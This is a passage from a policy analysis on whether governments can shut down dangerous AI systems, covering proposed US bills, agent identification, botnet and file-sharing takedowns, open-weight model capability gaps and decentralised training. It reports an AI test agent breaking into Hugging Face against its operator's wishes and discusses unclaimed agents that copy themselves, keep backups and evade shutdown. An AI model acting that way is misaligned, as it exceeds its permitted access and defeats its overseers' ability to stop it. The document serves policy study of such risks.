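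The clearest example of displacement in 2026 is Hugging Face, which moved to an open-weight model because closed models refused its requests, not because a government had switched them off. This suggests that users with the right skills and hardware do switch to open-weight models when they can't use closed ones, and that developers could reduce this by giving legitimate defenders better access to closed models.

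Displacement matters most when the danger comes from users. Criminals misusing a closed model can look for another one if it is shut down. But when a model acts against its operator's wishes, as in the OpenAI case, switching it off doesn't give anyone a reason to repeat the attack with an open model. Legitimate customers might still leave, but the order would have stopped the system causing the harm.

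### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on defence and tracing. The bill, announced on September 9, would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling AI agents (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

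An organisation that followed these standards would keep a continuously updated inventory of every agent on its systems. It would verify who built each one and who was operating it, watch for agents that exceeded their approved limits, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time. The standards would also cover logs that nobody can secretly alter, so that investigators could reconstruct what an agent had done.

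Defence lets the owner of a network stop an agent that is using the network. A hospital could block an agent on its own systems without the government having to find the agent's operator or order a developer to shut down the underlying model for everyone else.

ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had expected 60 percent.

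NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. Sabin reports that they would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Large suppliers to the government could therefore adopt the standards, while a small clinic with no federal contracts could ignore them.

The bill may be compatible with a shutdown mandate. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI support both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act. Gottheimer also wants compulsory checks before models are released. In November he and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension. Gottheimer has also called for more staff and money for the federal cybersecurity agency so that it can help defend water systems, hospitals and local governments.

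### How agent identification would work

The Stop Rogue AI Act leaves the technical design to NIST. Infoblox, a network security company that supports the bill, wants the standards to build on the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. One possible design would work like this:

1. A company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other under its own domain name.
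2. A trusted organisation checks the company's identity and issues a credential linking that identity to the published key.
3. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it makes.
4. The computer receiving the request looks up the published key and checks the signature. It then decides what the agent may do and records the request.
5. If the agent misbehaves, the network's owner blocks it. The issuer can also revoke the credential, so that other networks that check it will refuse the agent too.

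Suppose a hospital lets a supplier's AI agent check how many bandages are in stock, and the agent starts opening patient records. The hospital can see whose agent it is, block it and call the supplier, which can stop the agent and find out what went wrong. Identification works well here because the supplier wants the hospital's business and has no reason to hide.

A criminal trying to hide could run an agent without a credential, steal someone else's, or register a front company. A valid signature shows only that whoever sent the request had the secret key, so the agent may still be unsafe or its operator dishonest.

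Gottheimer compares the bill to requiring licence plates on cars. Plates help catch dangerous drivers partly because police can stop cars without them. The equivalent for agents would be to refuse any without a valid credential. A hospital can do this on its internal network, where it decides what may connect. This is harder for a public website, because it has to admit people without credentials and an agent can operate a web browser much as a person does. Requiring every visitor to prove their identity would catch more agents but also end anonymous browsing.

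A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give operators a reason to identify themselves. The AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission and guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). A business that wants its shopping agent to work on those platforms would probably register, but someone planning to break into a platform would have less reason to, because they don't need guaranteed access.

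The Hugging Face intrusion shows both the value and the limits of identifying agents. If OpenAI's test agents had signed their requests, Hugging Face might have known days earlier whom to call. But the agents got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's own software run their code, so a credential check on incoming requests might not have detected them. They also worked from many short-lived environments, which makes blocking them one by one less effective.

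Of the five test cases, identification would help most with closed models and commercial hosts, whose operators have reputations to protect. It could help a target limit the damage from an unclaimed agent, even if it didn't reveal who started the agent. It would do nothing about a private copy of a model that someone uses offline, because the copy never connects to a network that could require identification.

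### The risk that defence is too slow

The best objection to the fourth approach is that defenders may not have enough time. By late May, according to Krikorian, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find and report 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and their maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6 percent. Some reports were probably recent, and most of the flaws could not be used in an attack as they stood. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, but few projects have as many engineers.

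Krikorian uses these figures to argue for wider access to the model, so that more people can find and fix flaws. The figures also support the case against it. If finding flaws is quick and fixing them is slow, giving everyone a better tool for finding them could help attackers first. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Some harms also have no equivalent of a patch. If a model helps someone make a new pathogen, the defence might be a vaccine that takes months to develop and distribute.

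A shutdown order could give defenders some of that time. Krikorian concedes that the June order may have gained "friction and time, which is worth something", although he doesn't think friction amounts to safety. A few weeks would let a well-staffed team fix its most serious flaws, but would help a volunteer project less if nobody was available to do the work.

An order can also be worthwhile even if it misses many systems. Suppose closed models account for 80 percent of the harm a government expects from misuse in an emergency, and the government can shut them all down. The order prevents that 80 percent if nobody switches to an open-weight model, and 40 percent if half of the misuse moves to open-weight models that work equally well. It prevents nothing only if all of the misuse moves to equally good substitutes. The government would have to weigh the harm prevented against the harm to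 legitimate users who lose the service.

Defence is also harder when a system can copy itself, because an agent that one network has blocked may already be running on another. Shutting down the first copy is most useful before the system spreads, which may be before anyone notices that it is dangerous.

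## Whether copies can be found and stopped after they spread

The four approaches rest partly on different guesses about how well a government could deal with an AI system after it has spread. No government appears to have tried to shut down a decentralised one. The June order to Anthropic, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls unprecedented, concerned closed models. Italy came a little closer in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the order did not cover DeepSeek's published weights, which Italians could still download.

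The best evidence therefore comes from file-sharing networks and from botnets, which are networks of infected computers. Courts and police have been trying to stop both for more than twenty years. How well they have succeeded depends on whether the aim was elimination, which leaves no working copy anywhere, or reduction, which leaves fewer copies running or makes them harder to get.

### File-sharing networks

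Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers. The songs did not pass through Napster's servers, but the servers held an index of who had which song, and users needed it to find songs. Record companies sued, and in March 2001 a federal court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs out of the index. Napster claimed to have blocked more than 1.7 billion song files by April 10, according to the Pew Research Center (2001).

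Napster use fell within weeks. The research firm Webnoize estimated that downloads dropped from almost 2.8 billion in February to 1.59 billion in April, and that the average user shared 37 files in April, down from 220 in March. CBS News' *Webnoize Says Napster Use Drops* adds that people had downloaded heavily in February because they expected a shutdown, which makes the fall look larger. Pew found a smaller drop in its own spot checks, from 180–200 shared files per user in January to 70–80 in the spring.

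In July the court ordered Napster to disable file transfers until it could comply fully. A federal appeals court upheld that order in *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002). Napster settled with the record companies for about $26 million and went bankrupt (University of Oregon, *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*).

File sharing continued after the court stopped Napster. In August 2001 people downloaded more than 3 billion files through four other networks, more than Napster had handled in February, Adweek reported. Between March and August, Napster's users fell by 49 percent to 5.5 million, while users of other services rose by almost 500 percent to 6.9 million, according to estimates by the research firm Jupiter in Stereophile's *No Slowdown in File Sharing*. These figures put the total at about 12 million in both months, although anyone who used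 two services is counted twice. By October a single rival network typically had 1.3 million people logged on at once, close to Napster's peak of 1.57 million, according to Hits Daily Double's *Use of Napster Alternatives Increases Again*. The order may still have had some lasting effect that these totals don't show, because file sharing might have grown even faster if Napster had stayed open.

Kazaa, MusicCity and Grokster each gave away software that connected to the same file-sharing network. No company ran a central index that could be shut down. Instead, the software used some users' faster computers to keep track of nearby files. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies could be liable for promoting such software as a way to infringe copyright. Grokster agreed to pay $50 million and stop distributing its program. That prevented new downloads from Grokster, but people who already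 had the program could go on sharing files.

BitTorrent spreads the work further by dividing each file into pieces, which everyone downloading the file also uploads to others. Its weak points are the websites that help people find files. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known one, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but the site was back within three days. British courts later ordered internet providers to block such sites. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did little to reduce piracy, because users moved to other sites or got round the block. Blocking 53 sites together in November 2014, however, left users with fewer obvious alternatives. Visits to those sites fell by about 90 percent, and visits to all piracy sites fell by about 16 percent across the users in the study.

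### Botnets

Criminals and spies build botnets by infecting other people's computers with malware and controlling them remotely. The infected computers are spread across homes and offices in many countries, like private copies of an open-weight model. Police have nevertheless cleaned thousands at a time, because the malware regularly contacts a control server for instructions.

Emotet, one of the largest botnets, spread through spam and let other criminals install their own malware. In January 2021 foreign police working with the FBI got into its servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million apparently infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that the police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine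 Emotet update, and it cut them off from the criminals. In April the police made the computers uninstall Emotet.

The botnet returned that November. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The new network was small at first, and researchers expected it to take many months to regain its former size. An operation that reached almost every infected computer had stopped Emotet for only ten months.

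Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used the KV botnet to hide its attacks on American infrastructure. The botnet was mostly old home and small-office routers that no longer received security updates from their makers. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI used the botnet's own control system to delete the malware remotely, SecurityWeek reported. The operation cleaned hundreds of routers in the United States, but the Justice Department warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that restarting a router would undo the protection against reinfection.

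The hackers tried to rebuild the network almost immediately. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, describes how they connected to 3,045 devices between December 8 and 11, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. They also had a backup server running by December 5, a day before a judge signed the first warrant. Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the hackers' control servers as it found them, and by the end of January it could see no new ones. Black Lotus Labs concluded that the main part of the botnet was no longer active. However, SecurityWeek later reported that another security firm, SecurityScorecard, thought the botnet had re-emerged.

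A related network called JDY, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, survived. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650 in January 2024, probably because the hackers were busy rescuing the main network. By mid-2026 it had more than 1,500 again, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. JDY had previously used only two models of Cisco router, but by then it included devices from at least seven manufacturers.

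The malware PlugX is the closest parallel to an AI agent that nobody is responsible for. Chinese hackers built a version that copied itself onto USB drives, and it kept spreading after they lost control of it. The French security company Sekoia took over the server that infected computers were still contacting. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aime and Meslay (2024) counted 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries that contacted the server over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day.

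Sekoia found that it could send PlugX a command to delete itself. Using it on strangers' computers raised legal problems, so the company gave its data to the authorities in the affected countries and let them decide. The FBI obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by January 2025, according to the Justice Department. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that operations in ten countries targeted another 5,539 addresses. These figures add up to about a tenth of the addresses that contacted the server on a typical day, though the comparison is rough because several computers can share an address. According to SecurityWeek, the command also could not reach unplugged USB drives or computers kept off the internet.

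Police were still attacking control systems in 2026. In March the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices. Krebs on Security reports in *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) that other botnets had already copied the way one of the four spread and were competing for the same vulnerable devices. In November the Justice Department announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that investigators had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized American domain names that criminals used to control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to help identify and warn the owners of infected systems.

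### Why independent copies are different

The Emotet, KV and PlugX removals all used a command channel that reached many infected machines. An open-weight model has no such channel, because a file of weights doesn't connect to a server. Copies of the same model aren't connected to each other either, so police who seize one can't use it to find or delete the others. They also can't measure their progress as Sekoia could when it counted the PlugX machines still contacting its server, because nobody knows how many private copies of a popular model exist.

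Governments could sometimes act through the programs that run models instead. Ollama's desktop version updates itself, so a government could order the developer to release an update that blocks a particular model. Ollama also accepts commands to delete models, and by default it doesn't require a password. Investigators could therefore technically delete a model from many of the 175,000 exposed machines that SentinelLABS found, if a court allowed it.

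The FBI may have relied on a shared weakness of this kind in Operation Masquerade, which secured routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 US states. The Justice Department describes stolen passwords and altered settings, rather than malware taking commands from a server.

But most botnet victims don't know that their computers are infected and have no reason to want the malware back. Someone running a model has usually chosen it and can turn off updates, switch to another program or download the weights again, so a remote deletion might be undone within hours.

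### Models withdrawn from download sites

Developers and platforms have tried to withdraw published models, though no government had ordered them to. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded two versions and reposted them on Hugging Face. Commercial hosts were still selling access to the larger version in 2025. The model's licence allowed both the reposting and the sale of access, and Microsoft made no serious effort to stop them.

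In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive.

After its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices, and GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a popular tool for downloading the weights. But the leaker had posted the model on BitTorrent, where the file stayed available as long as anyone kept sharing it.

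In all three cases the copies survived, even when the publisher acted within a day. Nobody seems to have measured how much the withdrawals reduced use, though some people who would have clicked a link on Hugging Face probably did not bother to look for the file elsewhere.

A platform under a government order could remove a model's page and also check the digital fingerprint of each uploaded weights file, rejecting any that matched the banned model. However, compressing a model or training it slightly further changes the fingerprint, and users often post compressed versions within days of a release. To catch altered copies, the platform would have to examine models that only resembled the banned one, and its decisions would not bind a site in another country.

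### What this means for the test cases

**An open-weight model on commercial hosts (case 2)** offers the best chance of a large reduction in use. The British website blocks suggest that a government should act against many hosts at once. Suppose ten hosts each serve a tenth of a model's users, and each has enough spare chips to take on 20 percent more work. If one host closes, the other nine can take on its customers. If six close on the same day, the remaining four can serve only 48 percent of the original demand until they add more chips.

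Stopping copies in many countries would take help from abroad. In the Emotet investigation, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and its overseas staff contacted authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised machines there. Those countries had reason to help because criminals were using Emotet to steal from people in many countries. They might be less willing to shut down a hosting company whose customers were using a model lawfully.

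**Copies on private machines (case 3)** are much harder to stop because the authorities have no shared server to take over. They could find machines that are visible on the internet and perhaps persuade or force some owners to delete the model. They could also make the weights harder for new users to find. Copies on offline computers would remain, like PlugX on an unplugged USB drive.

**A peer-to-peer AI network (case 4)** resembles Grokster's in that closing the project's website would leave existing users connected. But it is more vulnerable than file sharing, because people who rely on other people's machines to run a model need those machines for every answer, whereas a downloaded song stays on the user's computer after the network has gone. Investigators could join the network, record the internet addresses of machines that connect to them and ask internet providers to identify the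 owners. If enough volunteers left, the network would slow down or lose part of the model, and its remaining users might give up, though they could rebuild it later if they still had the weights. Software can also survive without such volunteers, as the cryptocurrency-mixing service Tornado Cash did after the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022.

For **an unclaimed agent (case 5)**, the authorities' chances of finding and stopping the copies depend on whether the copies communicate. If they take tasks from a common server or exchange messages there, the authorities can seize that server and may learn where the copies are. If each copy has its own accounts and instructions, the authorities may learn nothing about the rest by shutting one down. The KV hackers had a backup ready before the first warrant, and an agent could prepare one too. Detection might also come late. According to Lawfare,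 the KV botnet had been active since at least February 2022, nearly two years before the FBI acted.

### When reduction is enough

Whether it is worth shutting down only some copies depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. Suppose criminals use 1,000 copies of a model to send fraudulent messages, and the authorities shut down 950. The remaining 50 can send only a twentieth as many messages, so most of the harm stops. But if the danger is that the model can explain how to make a biological weapon, any one of the remaining 50 copies may be enough to cause the harm.

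The copies can also multiply again. If their number doubles every month, they will grow from 50 back to 1,000 in a little over four months. A government could repeat the operation every few months, as police do with botnets, or use the time to fix the weaknesses that the criminals exploit. Copies of large models may multiply more slowly because each one needs expensive hardware. For a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, the main limit is how many people want it.

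## How much capability lies outside any single company's control

The harm the surviving copies can do depends partly on how capable they are. A shutdown mandate on a few large companies covers most of the danger if open-weight models are much weaker than closed ones. But if open-weight models are only months behind, the mandate covers each dangerous new ability only for the months it takes them to catch up.

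### The gap in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into a single score.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap was the time between the two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated a closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

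This is a lenient test, since a model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average gap rose to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

Earlier estimates vary too much to show a clear trend. Epoch found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. A 2024 Epoch estimate, which *Beyond the Binary* cites, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

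*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, based on a different index. Raschka counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the developer published the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on November 4. By December 3 no open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

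The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on December 1. An American ban on publishing weights would have left the overall gap at about three months, because the leading open model is Chinese. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing instead, the gap would have been about six months.

The true gap may be larger than these figures indicate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four-month gap into nearly eight months. But private tests can also underrate open models, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret,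 and a host that runs a model badly will lower its score.

Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, such as the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so comparisons of released models leave these out. A mandate on large companies may be most useful for such models, since outsiders are least likely to have equivalents.

The gap could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. But this is a forecast, and Moonshot published a model only 64 days behind that same month.

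### The gap in hacking ability

A minister deciding whether to issue a shutdown order would care more about a model's dangerous abilities than about its general ability. Of these dangerous abilities, researchers have measured hacking best. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

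The institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The second, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI summarised the gap as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

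AISI warns that these results apply only to hacking. They don't measure how far open-weight models trail in helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. They also don't show whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

Lower prices partly make up for the gap. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed at the difficult steps.

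Kimi K3 was the next test of whether open models were catching up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed it shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not do so for any.

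On the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The simulation had no defenders, so the successful attempt shows only that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network after someone has directed it there and given it initial access.

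For a criminal, the difference between K3 and the closed models is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer would still face. K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models were already too good for restrictions on one closed model to matter much. The K3 results suggest this was premature. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model when it came out.

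Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives some support to Uren's view. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the long hacking tasks in Irregular's test. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 did only months later. But a first success is a low bar, and K3 may still succeed much less often than closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

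A model can be dangerous even when it is half a year behind the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before all users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build working attacks on users who did not have them yet. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

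An agent with no operator would have to obtain servers and keep itself running, which takes more than hacking skill. AISI reported in April 2025 that leading models could do parts of this in tests, such as renting cloud servers, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably.

### How long a mandate covers a new ability

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks without human help in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in June. In March, the government could stop every copy that has this ability with one order to the closed model's developer. The same order in July would leave the open-weight copies running. If hospitals need three months to fix the weaknesses, the five-month gap gives them enough time. If they need a year, they will spend the last seven months exposed to a model that nobody can switch off.

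Supporters of a mandate can reply that by June closed models will have newer abilities, which the mandate will also cover. This is a good reply when the danger comes from having the most capable model. For instance, a system that can escape its developer's control will probably appear first among the strongest models, and some attacks may work only against defenders with weaker AI.

When the danger comes from an ability that stays harmful however far other models advance, a shutdown mandate delays it by only a few months. If an open-weight model can guide someone through making a pathogen, it makes little difference that a newer closed model would give better instructions.

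### The hardware needed to run an open model

How many parties can run the strongest open models depends mainly on memory. Take a model with 1.05 trillion weights, such as Mistral Large 4. If each weight takes up 8 bits, or one byte, the weights occupy 1,050 gigabytes. An AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds only a small part of this, so the operator needs at least 14 of them:

1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, rounded up to 14.

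Storing each weight in 4 bits usually makes the model slightly less accurate, but halves its size to 525 gigabytes:

525 ÷ 80 = 6.6, rounded up to 7.

The model also needs working memory for each conversation it is handling. Seven chips would have only 35 gigabytes to spare, so an operator would more likely use a standard server with eight, which would leave 115 gigabytes. At $2 per chip-hour, renting eight chips costs $16 an hour, or nearly $12,000 for a month of continuous use. Few households would pay this, but a company or a university could.

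Many parties could still run such a model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of 15.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory. In groups of eight, that many H100s could hold almost two million copies of the trillion-weight model. This is only a rough upper limit, because a few large companies own most of the chips and use them for other things. But it suggests that the hardware requirement alone would still leave too many operators for a government to order each one to shut down.

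The requirement also helps enforcement by pushing most users of the strongest open models towards rented servers and commercial hosts.

A large model can run on less than a server full of AI chips. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion weights but uses about 55 billion to produce each word or piece of a word. At 4 bits per weight, those 55 billion take up 27.5 gigabytes. A workstation that held the whole model in ordinary memory and read 300 gigabytes per second could produce at most about 11 pieces a second. That would be slow for a business with many customers but adequate for an agent working overnight. A peer-to-peer network could also split the 525-gigabyte model among 17 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

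Smaller models weaken the hardware limit further. A model with 35 billion weights takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model this size, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship from a year earlier, scored 142.0, a difference within the margin of error. In August 2025, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

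An ability that first appears in a closed model might therefore reach rented servers within about half a year and privately owned computers within about a year. The later date matters more for a shutdown order because private machines are the hardest to reach. The estimate is uncertain for hacking and other long tasks, where a model can do worse than its short-test results suggest, as V4-Pro did.

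### Training a model over the internet

Companies have trained all the leading open-weight models and chosen to publish them. A government could try to cut off the supply by stopping those companies, but this would be harder if strangers could train a strong model together over the internet.

Training usually takes place in one data centre because the chips have to communicate constantly. Each chip processes some of the training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results so they all start the next step with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they do this several times a second.

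Home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model by exchanging every change to its weights. Epoch AI calculated that, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending and receiving changes to all 671 billion of DeepSeek V3's weights, at 32 bits each, would take about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 such updates, so the communication alone would take more than 5,000 years.

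DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the machines communicate less often. It works like this:

1. Each participant starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each trains its copy separately for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. The participants send each other the total change in their weights.
4. They combine those changes into one updated model, and everyone continues from there.

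With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years become about ten. Sending each change in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut this to two and a half years. Other methods send only the most important changes or communicate while training continues.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of computing. Going from one participating group of machines to eight is equivalent to losing about a third of the computing. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, a network of 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a data centre to train an equally good model.

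DiLoCo also requires each participant to have enough memory for the whole model, so home computers can't use it to train large models. The company Pluralis Research avoids this requirement by giving each machine only some of the layers, much as Petals does for inference. It compresses the data passing between machines by up to 100 times, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a network of volunteers.

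The best-documented run produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the company Prime Intellect. Thirty contributors supplied the computing power. Their machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. The run took 6 × 10²² computing operations. Epoch estimates that the model would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, far below the 145 of the laptop-sized Qwen model. The company Nous Research worked on a model with 40 billion weights, and another group was training one with 72 billion in December 2025.

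At that time, the largest training runs over the internet had used up to about 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch compares this with its estimate of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about a thousand times as much. But someone who wants a capable model and doesn't need the best one doesn't need that much compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times what the largest internet runs used.

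The same figures show that a strong open model can be trained with relatively little computing. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million, well below the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. Experiments and failed runs would add to the total. A volunteer network would still need Moonshot's data and expertise to get the same result from the same computing.

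### How far internet training could grow

The computing used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that internet training will keep growing this fast for that long, because the early runs were tiny and later ones will need far more machines.

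To estimate a limit, Epoch looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than any known model had used.

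Epoch concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many people would join. Bitcoin's participants earn money, and Folding@home peaked when people wanted to help with research during the Covid-19 pandemic. A project to train an AI model would need to give owners of expensive chips an equally strong reason to join.

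If such a project did attract enough people, it would be hard to supervise because it would not need the large, easily detected data centres that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as attractive to regulators. Checking where chips are located would not show that hundreds of small groups of chips in different countries were training the same model.

Volunteers can also improve a model that a company has already published, which takes less communication between machines than training a new one. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems that a program could mark. A smaller group of machines then used the marked attempts to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines generating attempts could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for each update. A network like this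 could start from the strongest open-weight model available, even if every company stopped publishing new ones.

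## Whom the law allows a government to order

A government that finds a dangerous copy of a model still needs legal authority over the machine or over someone who can switch it off. No court appears to have ruled on a shutdown order for a decentralised AI system. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service whose developers deliberately gave up the ability to turn it off.

### Tornado Cash

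Cryptocurrency payments are usually easy to follow, because anyone can read the blockchain, the shared ledger that records them. Tornado Cash hides the link between sender and recipient. A user might pay 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a pool shared with many others and receive a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address, and an outsider can't tell which deposit it came from.

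The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a request. Judge Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the developers could at first change the pools, but in 2020 they permanently removed this ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody, including the developers, could alter the pools, delete them or turn a user away.

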